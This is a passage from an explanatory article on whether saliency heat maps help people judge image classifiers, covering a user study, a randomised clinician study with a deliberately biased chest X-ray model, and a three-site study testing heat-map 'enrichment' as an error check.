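Grad-CAM gave significantly better estimates than LIME and guided backpropagation, and significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. The differences are small, and because every participant saw maps, the study can't show whether any of these methods is better than showing no map. Ratings of trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three, although guided backpropagation scored best on the mathematical measures.

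Few of those measures predicted how well people did. People made better estimates when a larger share of the heat fell inside the box around the object, for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, and when deletion scores were better, for guided backpropagation and LIME. For several other measures, the relation was the opposite of what the researchers expected. For example, people shown LIME maps made worse estimates when the insertion scores were better. A good score on such a measure therefore can't replace testing the maps on people.

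### Clinicians with a biased model

In a randomised study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians decide how much weight to give a biased classifier's answer. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They were shown short case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it.

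Each clinician saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. The models' predictions were randomly shown with or without explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

| Model | Change in accuracy without maps | Change in accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
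| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would make up for only about two thirds of the loss caused by the biased model.

The maps did show signs of the bias, highlighting irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand the explanation as well as what it communicates. Bone density may be particularly hard to recognize on a map. Ribs lie in front of the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a clinician could easily mistake heat on the ribs for a sign that the model was using the lungs.

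### An error check at three sites

Software could also inspect the maps and warn about answers that are probably wrong. To test this idea, Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both models on 25,554 test X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding (such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung) on one X-ray.

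A model flags a finding when its score exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose using NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so a working error check could have caught many errors.

The Grad-CAM maps located the findings poorly. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the hottest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. The radiologists' rate was 88.8%. Results varied widely by finding. DenseNet-121's rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

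For the error check, the researchers reduced each map to one number, which they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the picture that the region covers}}$$

If the region covers half of the picture and contains 80% of the heat, $E$ is 1.6. If the heat is spread evenly, $E$ is 1. A high value means that the map is plausible in the limited sense that the heat lies in a part of the body where the finding could be.

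To measure how well this number separates correct flags from wrong ones, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a useless number, that chance is 0.5. They compared it with the model's confidence, meaning how far its output lay above the threshold. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a check that already used confidence and the model's agreement with itself on a mirrored X-ray. All the figures are for DenseNet-121.

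| Site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, enrichment alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it changed the result by at most 0.005. Across both models and all sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011.

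The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between heat maps and errors reversed. The researchers had fitted the combined check on NIH data, where flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often after accounting for confidence and mirror agreement. The fitted check therefore gave lower scores to flags with plausible maps. In Hanoi, those flags were right more often, so the check lowered the scores of the wrong flags. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same change on smaller samples, so a quirk of Grad-CAM is unlikely to be the cause.

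Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. If enlarged hearts always gave concentrated maps and thickened lung linings always gave diffuse ones, concentrated maps would go with errors at a hospital where most wrong flags were for hearts, and with correct answers at one where most were for linings. This could happen even if the maps couldn't separate right from wrong flags for either finding. The data fit this explanation fairly well, because enrichment was typically close to useless within single findings at both the NIH and Hanoi. The labels also differ, because the NIH's come from automatic reading of reports, so some of the "wrong" flags there were probably real findings that the labels missed.

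Refitting the check with labelled cases from Hanoi gave enrichment the right sign, but the gain for flagged findings was too small to distinguish from zero. Local refitting did help detect findings the models had missed. At Stanford, for example, adding enrichment improved the result by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues think local labels would be better used to adjust thresholds and confidence scores. With the NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 detected less than 1% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema) at Stanford, although it ranked those X-rays fairly well.

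Confidence was a modest guide to which flags were wrong, but a more dependable one than enrichment. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the highest confidence lowered the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

### Plausible maps and correct decisions

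A map can be plausible, meaning that it marks places where an expert would expect the evidence to be, even when the classifier's decision is wrong. Suppose a classifier mistakes the shadow of a nipple for a nodule in the lung. The shadow lies over the lung and looks like a nodule, so the class score is high and the map marks the shadow. A radiologist would find the location sensible, but the patient has no nodule.

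A confident false positive can have a convincing map because the classifier responded strongly to features in the chest, as it would for a true positive. With an averaging head like DenseNet-121's, the map only shows where the evidence already counted in the class score is located.

The Hanoi results show that a plausible map can say little about whether a flag is correct. DenseNet-121 made 1,160 flags there, of which 504 (43.4%) were correct. Fewer than 3% of the flags had an enrichment below 1, so rejecting them would have raised the share of correct flags to only about 45%, even if all of them had been wrong.

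A correct answer can also come with an implausible map. In the husky study, the classifier correctly labelled wolves on snow, but LIME marked the snow. An error check that rejected answers with implausible maps would have rejected these correct ones. The maps were still useful because the students were judging whether the classifier would work elsewhere, and its reliance on snow was a good reason to doubt that.

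The study by Chapagai and colleagues included no human readers, so it can't show what radiologists would do with these maps. Enrichment is also much cruder than a radiologist's judgement. It counts heat on the left lung as plausible even when the finding is in the right lung, but a radiologist who knew where to look might notice the mismatch. For a false positive, though, there is no real finding to compare with the map, so the radiologist would have to judge the X-ray itself.
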